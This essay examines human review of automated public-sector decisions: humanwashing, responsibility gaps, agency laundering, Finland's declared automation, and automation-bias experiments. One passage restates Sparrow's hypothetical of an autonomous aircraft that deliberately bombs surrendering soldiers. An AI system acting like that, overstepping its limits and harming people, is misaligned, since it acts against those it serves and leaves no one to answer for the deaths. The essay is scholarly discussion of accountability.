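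EDPS also adopts part of Green's remedy. It calls for institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says that organisations should not use a human reviewer to rescue a system that violates the law or fundamental rights. But it treats institutional review as an addition to human oversight, and much of the document explains how to make that oversight work. It recommends giving reviewers enough time, showing them examples of the system's failures, and having outside auditors check how often reviewers simply agree with the system. It also describes a technique from baggage screening, in which software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener whether she caught them. An agency could similarly plant faulty drafts in an official's queue.

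The document does not interpret the law, so it does not change what any agency must do. American policy has changed less. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI, in both the White House's policy framework and new state laws.

### Humanwashing

Some critics now object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare its use to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the damage it does. A supplier can sound reassuring by saying its product has a human in the loop, without saying what the human does.

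Wilson and colleagues trace part of the confusion about humans "in the loop" to engineering. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop, because its sensors send information to a person and she sends instructions back to its motors. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping her informed, without expecting her to act. They argue that decision software gains prestige from the engineering meaning, although the person's role is often closer to the colleague's. They accept the metaphor for systems that learn from people's corrections, but point out that such learning is not designed as oversight.

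Wilson and colleagues overstate the case when they say that decision systems have nothing like a control loop. If enough claimants appeal over late wages and the manager changes the income rule, feedback has changed the system, although slowly and at the claimants' expense. More usefully, they suggest that anyone who meets the phrase should ask whether the person helps train the system or make decisions and, if she helps make decisions, what effect she has and what evidence there is for it. They regard a reviewer with no evident effect as a likely sign of humanwashing. This extends Green's demand for evidence from public agencies to suppliers, journalists and researchers. However, they did not measure how often the phrase misleads, and evidence may be missing only because nobody has tested a reviewer who does her job.

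### Who is left to ask

Defenders of review can accept nearly all of this and reply that it describes review done badly. Spatola wants agencies to "design for judgment, not just for review", by making sure that staff have time to question an output and can override it in practice. Green's survey gives this reply some support. A policy that only restricts "solely" automated decisions, or only affirms an official's discretion, does not require meaningful input, so its failure is weak evidence of what a well-prepared reviewer could do.

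The weakness of this reply is that a defender can always say a failed reviewer needed better preparation. Better conditions may also not be enough. EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in which those overseeing hiring and lending software tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Green's proposal offers a way to resolve the argument by requiring the defender to specify the conditions and test them. Someone who believes in good review should welcome the trial. The two sides still differ over an agency that has no evidence yet. Green would not let it adopt the software, while a defender might let it go ahead with a reviewer because some check is better than none.

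No trial will persuade people who value the reviewer for reasons other than catching errors. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* presents human involvement as a moral decision and rejects the idea that designers may remove it as systems become more capable. On this view, the official matters because someone must answer for the refusal, and she may be the only person a claimant can question. Elish herself thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society cannot hold machines accountable in the same way.

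Green would reduce reviewers' accountability without ending it, and make the agency answer for its choice of software. The public could then question more people, including whoever signed the justification for counting income by calendar month. But institutional review can be as much a formality as an official's signature. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Even a public review with real power might approve a harsh system if most voters never expect to claim benefits.

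A successful trial can also go out of date. Spatola found that people given direct answers came to rely on them more over time, and then missed even obvious errors. Officials who catch 15 of the 20 faulty drafts before the software is adopted may catch far fewer two years later, so the agency would have to keep testing them.

Approval in advance also cannot deal with a circumstance that nobody foresaw. If no one at the public review thought of late wages, the claimant still gets a refusal. The justification on file explains why the agency chose the software, but to get her money she needs someone who can look at her payslip and change the result. Green's procedure provides that person only if the agency's approved plan includes one.

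## Whether a machine's decision can leave no one responsible

A claimant who loses her housing benefit because of late wages may want to know whose fault it was, as well as how to get her money. Philosophers disagree about whether the question of fault always has an answer. Some argue that a machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible, and call this a responsibility gap. Others reply that the people who chose the machine are responsible, or that looking for a culprit is a mistake.

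Two versions of the benefits software help test these arguments. The fixed-rule version refuses anyone whose tax record shows more than €1,400 in a calendar month. The learned version is a neural network that the agency trained on 50,000 old claims and their outcomes, and it adjusts itself every night as new cases close. It also refuses the claimant, perhaps because an empty month followed by a large payment resembles past cases of undeclared work, but nobody at the agency can tell whether that is the reason.

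### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the debate its name. It begins with ordinary machines, for which people assign responsibility based on who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and whoever runs it as specified is responsible for the results. For example, a person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

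With a fourth premise that Matthias leaves unargued, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives in the light of them.
2. The makers of a machine that learns in use did not write the rules it acts on and cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. The people who operate the machine cannot predict or control those actions either.
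4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes to improve.

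Matthias does not extend this to conventional software. A programmer who writes every statement can inspect and correct it, so Matthias holds her responsible for whatever the program does wrong. The fixed income rule therefore leaves no responsibility gap in his sense. The analyst could read the condition he wrote and could have tested it on a claimant with late wages. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen late wages, the refusal was an ordinary accident. Matthias observes that people already blame nobody when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and society bears the loss.

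His premises fit the learned version much better, though how well depends on how it learns. If the agency had trained the network once and then frozen it, staff could have run thousands of trial claims through it, some with late wages, before it refused anybody. They still could not have read its reasons, but they would have had some idea of what it would decide. A network that changes every night can pass such a test and fail it a few days later.

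Matthias considers having a human expert check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He dismisses the idea because the program is meant for places that have no expert, and says that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. The benefits agency has kept its expert, but with five minutes per claim she can foresee little more than the analyst can.

### A war crime with nobody to try

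Sparrow (2007) defends the fourth premise in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

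The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The more the weapon learns and chooses for itself, the less they control it, so blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who launched it accepted a risk, as she would with artillery, but if the weapon really picks its own targets, she would be answering for a choice she did not make. Holding the machine responsible makes sense only if it can be punished, which for Sparrow means that it can suffer in a way that would oblige us to make amends if we punished it wrongly. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to spare people from fighting.

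Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He argues that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, because killing people when nobody is answerable treats them like vermin. He concludes that armies should not use weapons for which nobody can answer, whereas Matthias thinks that society cannot realistically give up learning machines.

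Sparrow's argument does not apply to the benefits software based on machine learning. He grants that if a weapon's autonomy only means that it is hard to predict, it may be similar enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. A network that sorts claims is hard to predict but has no ends of its own, so by his reasoning the manager who put it to work is responsible for its refusals. Matthias would not hold her responsible, because she could not foresee them. The two founding arguments for the gap therefore lead to different conclusions about the kind of system a benefits agency is most likely to buy.

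Some writers reject the fourth premise. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that AI systems can deserve blame, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that third parties and the state should be able to hold accountable either a harmful AI or an entity associated with it, such as its owner. Neither idea helps the claimant much unless a person or a fund is answerable for the machine, since the network has no money to pay her and cannot reopen her case.

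### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software produced. A gap in public accountability arises when officials cannot justify a decision to a public forum. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. Because this gap concerns future harm, it can exist before anything has gone wrong.

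The two versions of the software do differently on each.

| Gap | Fixed income rule | Learned network |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | None of Matthias's kind, since the analyst could inspect and test the rule | Possible, if nobody could have foreseen this refusal |
| Moral accountability | The official can say only that she approved a draft; the analyst could explain the rule | The official is no better off, and the analyst cannot explain the refusal either |
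| Public accountability | A tribunal can examine the rule, provided that the supplier does not keep it secret | A tribunal can examine test results, but there is no written rule to read |
| Active responsibility | The analyst thinks that fairness to claimants is the official's business, and she thinks that the income definition is his | The same, and nobody may have the job of watching how the network changes |

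So the fixed rule can fail on three of the four counts without any machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point about bureaucracies in general, and add that private suppliers' secrecy can make the problem worse. They cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain why their welfare systems had failed in some American states.

Naming a reviewer for the decision may provide someone to blame without closing the other gaps. Sparrow raises a similar worry about fighter pilots, who see icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe. If the icons are wrong, it is doubtful that the pilot should answer for firing. *Owning Decisions*, an article on software that advises human decision-makers, distinguishes accountability, which concerns blame and sanctions, from attributability, which concerns whether an act expresses something about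 the person who did it. An official who signs a refusal she would never have reached herself might be disciplined for it, even though it hardly reflects her own judgment.

### Why there might be no gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates any such gap and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents part of Tigard's case as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, and the demand that someone be responsible was never legitimate, so there is still no gap.

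The second half of the dilemma is unconvincing because the refusal, unlike a hailstorm, was a decision an agency made about the claimant under a law that entitles her to benefit. When officials decided claims, she could have asked one of them to answer for the decision. A defender of the gap can say that she has now lost that option.

In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard also treats the demand for answers as one way people locate responsibility. If the fixed rule led to the refusal, the claimant can question the official and then the analyst, who can say why he counted income by calendar month or admit that he never thought about it. If the network led to it, the last person she can question is the manager, who can explain why she uses the network but not why it produced this refusal.

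In reply to worries about opacity, Tigard points out that adults, too, often fail to give adequate reasons for what they do. *Find the Gap* agrees that gaps in knowledge and control are routine in human life, and concludes that if they were enough to abolish responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. But it finds that Tigard does not justify the practices he relies on, and it justifies them by their effects, since holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. An agency that has to answer for its network's refusals will probably test the network more carefully in future, even if it could not have foreseen those refusals. *Mele's Digital Zygote* asks how anyone could match penalties on developers to the harm a network does when the network is so opaque. If the penalties fall more or less at random, they will not teach developers much.

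### Who answers for choosing the machine

A more direct reply to Matthias places the blame on the earlier decision to use the machine. The manager could not foresee this refusal, but she could foresee that a network nobody understands would make some refusals nobody could explain, and she used it anyway. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this reasoning to military commanders and to a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing its behaviour is unpredictable. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions. Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harm from autonomous systems, likewise traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate. Even Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be at fault for selling lifts without proper warnings, though he considers that a separate matter from the executive's lost half hour.

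Suppose the manager had been careful. Officials used to wrongly refuse 300 of every 10,000 claims, and in trials the network wrongly refuses 100. She publishes the results, hires staff to handle appeals, and switches the network on. The claimant with the late wages is among those it wrongly refuses. It is hard to say that the manager did wrong, because keeping the officials would have harmed more people. The argument from deployment works against a reckless agency but not a careful one, so Matthias's gap is most plausible when the agency has been careful.

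It also looks less alarming there. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame if the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect. For a similar reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. In the benefits case, 100 errors are better than 300 only if they do not all fall on people with irregular wages, who may not have been among the original 300.

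The law can avoid some of this by not requiring fault. Under strict liability, a person or company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A legislature could use either rule to make the agency compensate everyone its software wrongly refuses. Matthias says that the gap threatens legal liability as well as morality, and strict liability addresses the legal problem by dropping his requirement of control and foresight. The analogy with employees is weaker, because an employer normally pays for an act that was somebody's fault, and with the network, nobody may be at fault.

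Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that compensation alone lets a rich company treat damages as a running cost, and leaves carelessness unpunished when it happens to harm nobody. Criminal law is harder to adapt because it usually requires intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, since the agent is not a legal person and its developer could not predict what it would do.

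### How institutions lose track of responsibility

Helen Nissenbaum gave a different explanation in 1996, before Matthias wrote about learning machines. She identified four barriers to accountability in computing, all of which can keep a claimant refused by the fixed rule from holding anyone accountable.

- **Many hands:** the analyst defined income, the supplier wrote the code, the manager approved it and the official signed the refusal, so each can point to the others.
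- **Bugs:** staff who think that all software has errors put the refusal down to bad luck and do not ask who should have tested the rule.
- **Blaming the computer:** "the system refused your claim" sounds like an explanation and ends the conversation.
- **Ownership without liability:** the supplier keeps an owner's rights, including the right to keep its code secret, while its contract disclaims responsibility for harm.

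On this view, people have lost track of responsibility because of arrangements they made and can change. The agency can write liability into the supplier's contract and name a person to answer for the income definition. Nissenbaum herself called for clear standards of care in making software and for strict liability in some cases.

Her barrier about bugs also bears on Matthias's argument that a machine which learns by trial and error must make mistakes. That may be true of the network as a whole, but not every mistake has to reach a claimant. The agency could let the network experiment on copies of old files, or have someone review refusals before the letters go out.

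The problem of many hands is the hardest of the four to solve, because it can arise even when people are trying to be accountable. For example, suppose three officials hear a claimant's appeal. They will uphold the refusal only if she earned too much and the agency had told her about the rule. Anna thinks both are true. Ben thinks she earned too much but that nobody told her. Carla thinks the agency told her but that she did not earn too much. If they vote on each question separately, each passes by two to one and the refusal stands, although Ben and Carla both believe she should win.

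*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about settings like this. Any procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and avoids what they call fragmentation of responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result. Removing the software would therefore not guarantee that someone was responsible.

### Agency laundering

An institution can also use the confusion on purpose. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call it agency laundering when someone hides responsibility for an outcome by handing the decision to another entity. As Danaher explains their view, machines are convenient for this because people doubt who is responsible for them and believe they are neutral and complex. Rubel and his co-authors give the example of Facebook, whose automated advertising system facilitated anti-Semitic advertisements. The company promised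 to change its practices but cited the system's complexity to deny responsibility for what had already happened. They reply that Facebook controlled the use of the system and profited from it, partly by saving the cost of having people approve the advertising categories.

Laundering differs from a gap because the responsible party exists and is hiding. If the benefits agency says that "the algorithm" refused the claimant under the fixed rule, the excuse is easy to expose, because someone can produce the line of code and the name of the manager who approved it. A fixed rule can still do great harm before anyone produces them, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. With the network, the agency can truthfully say that nobody knows why the claim failed. People then have to ask it about things it does know, such as who chose the network, how much the agency saved in salaries and what the trials found.

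An article on AIhub goes further and argues that whatever looks like a system "deciding" is always the product of objectives and permissions that people chose. This is useful for deciding where to investigate. But choosing a network's objectives is different from choosing each of its outputs, and Matthias's question is about the outputs.

### When a gap might be welcome

Both camps assume it would be bad if nobody were responsible, but Danaher, a legal scholar, thinks it is sometimes good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and whoever decides must fail somebody. The standard case is a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. A housing agency faces a similar choice if it has one ground-floor flat and two applicants, a family whose child uses a wheelchair and a disabled woman escaping a violent husband.

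An official who makes this choice will feel that she wronged whichever applicant she turned away, and others may blame her even though every option wronged someone. She could pass the choice to a colleague, but then the colleague would bear the distress. Danaher gives the example of moderators who look at traumatic material so that other social media users do not have to. A machine does not feel this distress. If society lets a machine choose and does not then look for someone to blame, the burden shrinks, but only because a responsibility gap stays open. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems in which people have good reason for confidence. The late-wages case falls outside it because the woman plainly qualified.

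Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget and the result is bad, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves, because they chose to settle the matter that way. Danaher answers that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it could not be, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. He adds that perhaps nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not a machine makes it.

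Each answer has a weakness. The arbitrator is a person who can explain how he divided the field, so the farmers' case contains no responsibility gap. And if nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, people could simply stop blaming the official, without handing the choice to a machine. Danaher might reply that people will not stop and that the official will blame herself in any case. That is plausible, but it makes the case for the machine depend on how people react rather than on what they deserve.

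Writing about opaque medical AI, Nyholm and Lang recommend nearly the opposite. They want the people involved to voluntarily take some responsibility for harm that is not strictly their fault. A housing manager could do this by meeting the family that lost the flat and explaining how the agency decides, without accepting that she did anything wrong. Of the four gaps, this would close the one in moral accountability but not the one in culpability.

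How much she could explain would depend on the software. If it uses a fixed scale, with so many points for a disability and so many for danger at home, somebody made the tragic choice when setting the points, and the family can argue with that person. Danaher concedes that algorithms can expose such trade-offs and make the burden heavier, and he suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable for that reason. But he also wants people to be confident, before they delegate, that the system engages with the moral trade-offs. It is hard to see how the housing agency could be confident of that if it had chosen a network because nobody could tell how it weighed them.

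## The case for automating openly, without a reviewer in each case

An agency that admits its software makes the decisions can no longer say that a person made them. Suppose the benefits agency stops asking an official to approve refusals. It publishes the income rule, tells each claimant that software applied it, and names the manager who approved the rule. Nobody checks a refusal before it goes out, and the agency doesn't claim that anyone does. Supporters of this arrangement think it can make an agency more accountable than nominal review does, and in some respects more accountable than if an official decided each case herself.

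### What is hard to find out about an official

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch officials awarded student grants before computers. The officials knew most of the students, sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on, and had great freedom over how much to award. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. These students lost money because officials gave them the kind of personal attention that would have helped the claimant with late wages.

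Applicants who suspect unfair treatment have trouble proving it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that people accused of discrimination may lie, and that honest people often do not know why they chose as they did. If an official grants 70% of men's claims and 60% of women's, she can probably give a reason for every refusal, but an investigator cannot tell whether she would have refused a man for the same reason.

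### What an auditor can do with a program

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what a learned program will do by reading its code. They want auditors to examine how people built it and then experiment on it. They distinguish the "trainer", a program that works through past data, from the "screener" it produces, which scores new applicants. People choose the outcome to predict, the information the screener may use, and the data and method for training it. If these people follow the standard procedure, any discrimination the screener adds must come from those choices.

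An auditor of the benefits agency's network would ask why the agency chose to predict officials' decisions on old claims instead of who had really qualified. If officials used to mistake late wages for undeclared work, the network has learned to make the same mistake.

The auditor can then enter the claimant's file again with €1,150 in each month. If the network now grants the claim, the timing of the payment caused the refusal. She can also take 10,000 files of people whose wages arrived on time, move one month's pay into the next, and count how many grants turn into refusals. Nobody could run that test on an official, because the official would recognise the files and know that someone was watching.

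An outsider with the same data can repeat the training. If the agency had hidden an instruction to mark down one group, the outsider's model should predict noticeably more accurately than the agency's, which would be a reason to investigate.

All this depends on access. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store the training data and other components for examination, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Bloch-Wehba observes in *Access to Algorithms* that when people ask how an algorithm reached a decision about them, governments often reply that the information is proprietary. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* argues that the code is usually unnecessary if agencies record their objectives and tests, and if contractors tell the agencies enough about how they developed the program. If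 the network changes every night, the agency must also save each version, or the auditor will test a different program from the one that refused the claim.

An auditor also finds only the problems she thinks to test for, and a claimant with a payslip is more likely than the auditor to suspect that late wages matter.

Accuracy is a separate argument for automation. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis that used an algorithm to rank defendants in New York bail cases by risk. By detaining the riskiest first, the courts could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. This figure was calculated from past cases, not tested in working courts. Coglianese and Lai (2022) say in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* that officials should ask whether people or software would do a particular job better, and should not expect software to be perfect.

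American law may require less explanation of automated decisions than critics suppose. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish "fishbowl" transparency, which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned" transparency, which requires government to give its reasons. They conclude that an agency can meet the legal requirement to give reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. They add that even when software alone determines the outcome, people designed it, chose to use it and can stop using it.

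That kind of explanation justifies the network as a whole, but it leaves the woman with late wages nothing to dispute. Under the fixed rule, the agency can tell her that it counted €2,300 for March, and she can answer with a payslip. The case for open automation is therefore stronger for written rules than for learned networks, even though an auditor can test both.

### From the street to the system

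Bovens and Zouridis describe three kinds of bureaucracy, which they distinguish by what computers do and whether officials still handle individual cases.

| Kind of bureaucracy | Handling of individual cases | Main source of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Officials meet people and decide; computers at most store data | The official on the case |
| Screen-level | Officials work through fixed electronic forms, and software assesses much of the case | Partly the official, increasingly the software's designers |
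| System-level | Software handles routine cases; staff answer questions and hear objections | System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts |

The student grants office went through all three. In the mid-1960s computers began to store students' details and print the officials' decisions. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, because a printed letter needs fixed categories, which in turn need fixed questions. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the typists' jobs started to disappear too.

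The officials pressing the button were doing nominal review, which Bovens and Zouridis suspect may be the worst of the three arrangements. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions were legally much sounder when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This finding appears in a footnote and concerns rule-based systems from around 2000, but it is a reason to automate a clear decision completely or leave it to a person.

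The grants office still exercised discretion when someone turned the law's provisions on students' travel expenses into an algorithm. That person chose an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis ask who checks the people who make such choices and to whom they answer. A student can object to her own grant or question a help desk employee, who did not write the algorithm, but neither lets her question the designer.

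They see this as a matter for politics as well as the courts, because designers are in effect drafting general rules. They propose that parliament examine how a new law will be implemented in software before it takes effect, and that an audit office or a separate authority inspect the systems afterwards. Agencies would also publish their decision trees online, so that a claimants' group could find the line that defines income and make the agency defend it. None of this happened as the two Dutch systems grew. Ministers and legislators approved the budgets and rule changes but never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

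Published rules can still be too rigid. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing could get a lower fine from the prosecutor. Under the automated system, the law no longer allowed this, and at first the collection agency did not print a telephone number on the fine. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result. They also recommend guaranteeing that a member of staff will look at a person's situation on request.

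### Rules that nobody enacted

The American law professor Danielle Citron made a more basic objection in *Technological Due Process* (2008), arguing that automated systems make general rules and decide individual cases at once, without the safeguards that apply to either. An American agency usually makes general rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, and decides individual cases by giving the person notice and a chance to be heard. Programmers routinely alter a rule when they translate it into code, as the benefits analyst did when he defined "income". They may not mean to make policy, but thousands of people then live under a rule that no legislature or authorised official adopted.

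Citron found that the promised records were often missing. The public benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. A claimant who got a hearing might face an officer who presumed the computer was right. Automation could also influence which policies an agency adopted. According to a legal services worker whom she cites, IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to program.

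Citron thinks automation has weakened two sets of safeguards, and she proposes remedies for each. For individuals, she wants notices that give people something to contest, and hearings that do not assume the computer is right. For general rules, she wants substitutes for the public procedure, so that outsiders can examine the rules inside the code. She also wants agencies to use "inquisitorial" quality control, in which officials look for errors themselves instead of waiting for a claimant to prove one.

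Part of Citron's argument is that the US courts' test for extra safeguards works badly for automated systems, because the cost of understanding a system comes once while the benefit grows with every error corrected. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against its burden on the government. Suppose an expert charges €20,000 to work out how the benefits software counts income, and the claimant stands to lose €500. The expert is not worth the money for that claim alone. But if the same definition of income leads to 400 such wrongful refusals, the claimants lose €200,000 between them, and the expert's fee is still €20,000.

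### Finland's declared refusals

Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, refuses some claims without a reviewer and publishes the name of the official who authorised this. People on social assistance, the country's last-resort benefit, can send Kela their medical bills, but basic social assistance does not cover fees for missed appointments. Kela's *Automatiskt avslag på utkomststödsfaktura och beslut vid uteblivet vårdbesök* (2026), a "deployment decision" dated 15 April 2026, lets a software robot refuse bills for these fees from 1 June 2026 if certain other conditions hold. It names Pirkko Kilpeläinen, head of the development unit, as the person who took the decision.

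The legal basis is an amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), in force since 1 May 2023. An authority may leave out human approval only if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. A person must have written the rules beforehand. Kela also says it uses no machine learning to make automated decisions, so it could not use anything like the learned network.

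A claimant may ask Kela, free of charge, to reconsider any part of a refusal, and the Act forbids the agency from automating that review. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that such a request brings the matter to a public official. After Kela's review centre rules, the claimant can appeal to an administrative court and then, with permission, to the Supreme Administrative Court.

The companion provisions in Riksdagen (2022), a document of Finland's parliament, come close to answering who checks the designers. An authority must record who approved the processing rules, and that person's job includes checking that the rules are lawful. It must appoint one person to be responsible for quality before launch and one for monitoring and errors afterwards. For at least five years after each decision, it must be able to show which rules it applied and at what stages a person took part.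 Public employees who do this work are subject to the criminal rules on official misconduct, much as civil servants are.

Lawmakers elsewhere, including in the UK, have also moved towards allowing more decisions without a reviewer. Cost is one reason. The Finnish Tax Administration estimates that without automation it would need about 2,000 more full-time staff, costing at least €110 million a year.

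### Where the position holds

The case for open automation depends on clear rules, inexpensive appeals, full logs and a named owner. Removing the reviewer does not by itself make a system accountable, as Michigan's fraud system showed. Finland has made some progress on all four conditions.

A fee for a missed appointment suits a clear rule, because the type of fee determines the decision. Kela's *Automatisk avvisning av utkomststöd på grund av utebliven inlämning av kontoutdrag* (2025) covers a harder case, in which software may turn down an application for social assistance because the bank statements are missing. It is easy to establish whether they are missing, but the reason may matter more, for instance if the applicant is in hospital. The KEHA Centre, which helps run Finland's employment services, even automates decisions under laws that leave much room for interpretation, if it has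 a settled practice of deciding such cases the same way. Counting income by calendar month could easily become a settled practice before anyone asked whether it was fair. Finnish Customs is more cautious and does not automate penalties.

There will be pressure to find more cases that look clear. *Clear News* (Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, 2026), a translation of Finnish plain-language news, reports that Kela is spending almost €600 million on a system that will raise the automated share of its decisions from about 20% to about 80%. Much of the increase may come from simple cases that staff still handle by hand. If it does not, Kela will have to turn matters of judgement into rules or miss its target.

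Free appeals help only the people who use them. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 appeal, the other 950 still go without the money. The University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, an account of research on the Finnish reform, describes citizens as becoming the administration's quality controllers. The researchers also studied how the law came about and found citizens' views conspicuously absent. Kela checks a random sample of its automated decisions by hand, but a sample can easily miss an error that affects few people.

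Logs can help an agency use one successful appeal to correct other people's claims. When the woman whose wages were paid late wins her appeal, the benefits agency can search its records for every claimant with an empty month followed by a double payment, and recalculate those claims with the two months averaged. If an official had made the mistake, the agency could do this only if the official had written down her reasoning. The agency still has to decide to search, and it will miss anyone whose circumstances aren't recorded in the data.

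Naming an owner assigns that task to a specific person. Finnish law requires an authority to correct a faulty procedure without delay and to document the error and its consequences. Separate rules govern the correction of decisions it has already made. But Kela's refusal letter names no contact person, only contact details and the web address of the deployment decision, where a determined claimant will find Kilpeläinen's name. The claimant cannot appeal against the deployment decision. To challenge the rule, she has to contest her own refusal, as someone must have done before the Dutch court rejected the algorithm for travel expenses.

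## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

An agency that removes its reviewer loses her corrections but also avoids the mistakes she would have added, and it has to count both to know which are more common. Psychologists began counting them in the 1990s, mostly with flight simulators, and many of the newer experiments involve doctors who use language models.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

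In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

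The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%. These were omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. These were commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions.

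The aid still improved the overall score. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. A manager who saw only those totals would reasonably keep the aid. But students with the aid did worst where it failed, and those are the only cases that need a reviewer.

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain the result.

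Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

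### Why people stop looking

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained many of the findings by how people divide their attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever a machine is already monitoring, and both experts and novices do this. The students' results only partly fit this explanation. They missed more events with the aid but were no better with the joystick, so any attention they saved did not improve their flying.

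Skitka also offered social explanations. People make less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. They also tend to obey authorities, and a computer can seem like one.
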